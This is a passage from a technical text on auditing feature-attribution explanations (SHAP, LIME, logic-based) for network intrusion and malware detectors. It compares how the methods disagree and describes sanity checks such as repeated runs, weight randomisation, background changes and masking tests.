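The comparison counts every feature with a positive SHAP score, however small, which favours the logic-based method. It also measures consistency by how much a feature's scores vary for SHAP, but by how often the feature appears for the logic-based method. In one flooding attack, for example, mean packet size contributed to every alert in the sample, but it looks unstable because its SHAP score ranged from 1.05 to 8.28.

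The methods also disagreed about which features matter. For one type of port scan, the time-to-live of the replies appeared in 97% of the logic-based explanations but had an average SHAP score of zero. Both results can be correct because the methods measure different things. Suppose a detector outputs 1, meaning an alert, unless the time-to-live has a value found in only one of 10,000 background records, when it outputs 0. SHAP gives the time-to-live a score of 0.0001 because it so rarely changes the output. The logic-based explanation has to guarantee the alert, so it must include the time-to-live, since that one value would cancel the alert. Logic-based attribution is therefore better than SHAP at finding features that matter only in rare cases, but worse at measuring what drives typical decisions.

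The feature on which SHAP and the logic-based explanations agreed most may be an artifact. In 5G-NIDD, the flow sequence number had the highest average SHAP score and appeared in every logic-based explanation for all but one attack type, where it appeared in 85%. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani treat such consistent features as highly relevant to recognising malicious activity. But if the sequence number counts flows in the order they were recorded, it works like a timestamp. The agreement is good evidence that the detector uses the sequence number, but the auditor still has to find out what it represents.

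### Routine checks

Planted-shortcut tests require retraining, so auditors also need cheaper checks on the explanations themselves.

*Repeated runs* reveal random variation from sampling but not errors that occur every time, and methods with no randomness pass automatically. LIME, for instance, was perfectly repeatable on two intrusion datasets, but not under protocol-aware sampling. Retraining the detector between runs is a stricter test, but the auditor should compare groups of features as well as single columns. In Mohammed and Zhang's experiment with 40% of the benign programs packed, four different byte sequences ranked first across five runs. All four came from digital certificates, so the group was stable even though the top-ranked sequence varied.

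*Randomising the model's weights* tests whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations from some popular image methods depended on neither the weights nor the training data. Tree ensembles have no such weights, but the auditor can train one on shuffled labels instead. If a feature ranks just as high for the randomised model, its rank probably comes from the data or the reference input. This check might have caught the PDF detector's page-marker feature, which was present in every file. An explanation that passes the check depends on the model but could still be wrong.

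Changing the background data shows whether a feature's ranking depends on the choice of background. The auditor could try benign records, records of other attacks, and records from a separate recording session. If a feature ranks high against only one of these, the auditor should report which one. But an artifact that has the same value in the explained records and in every background will get an attribution of zero each time.

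Attribution methods can agree because they share an assumption. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.91 on three datasets between their versions of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which used the same neural network and the same kind of reference record. On one of those datasets, the correlation between LIME and SHAP for the neural network was −0.14. Methods can disagree because of random sampling, different stand-ins for missing features or different rules for dividing credit among features. The auditor can narrow down the cause by giving both methods the same background data and more samples. Any remaining disagreement probably comes from how the methods divide credit or what they are designed to measure.

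*Masking the top features and then random ones* tests whether the ranking is better than chance. The auditor masks the top ten features, then many random sets of ten, and compares the changes in the detector's score. For Android apps, the random features should be drawn from those the app has. Most possible features are absent from any one app, so setting them to zero changes nothing, and even a poor ranking would look good by comparison. If masking the top features changes the score no more than masking random ones, the explanation is suspect, although the detector may be using other features that carry the same information. A large drop in the score may come partly from masking that creates impossible inputs, and it doesn't rule out further shortcuts lower in the ranking.

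These checks are not enough when the auditor doesn't control the model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* notes that an adversary can make a biased model's LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.
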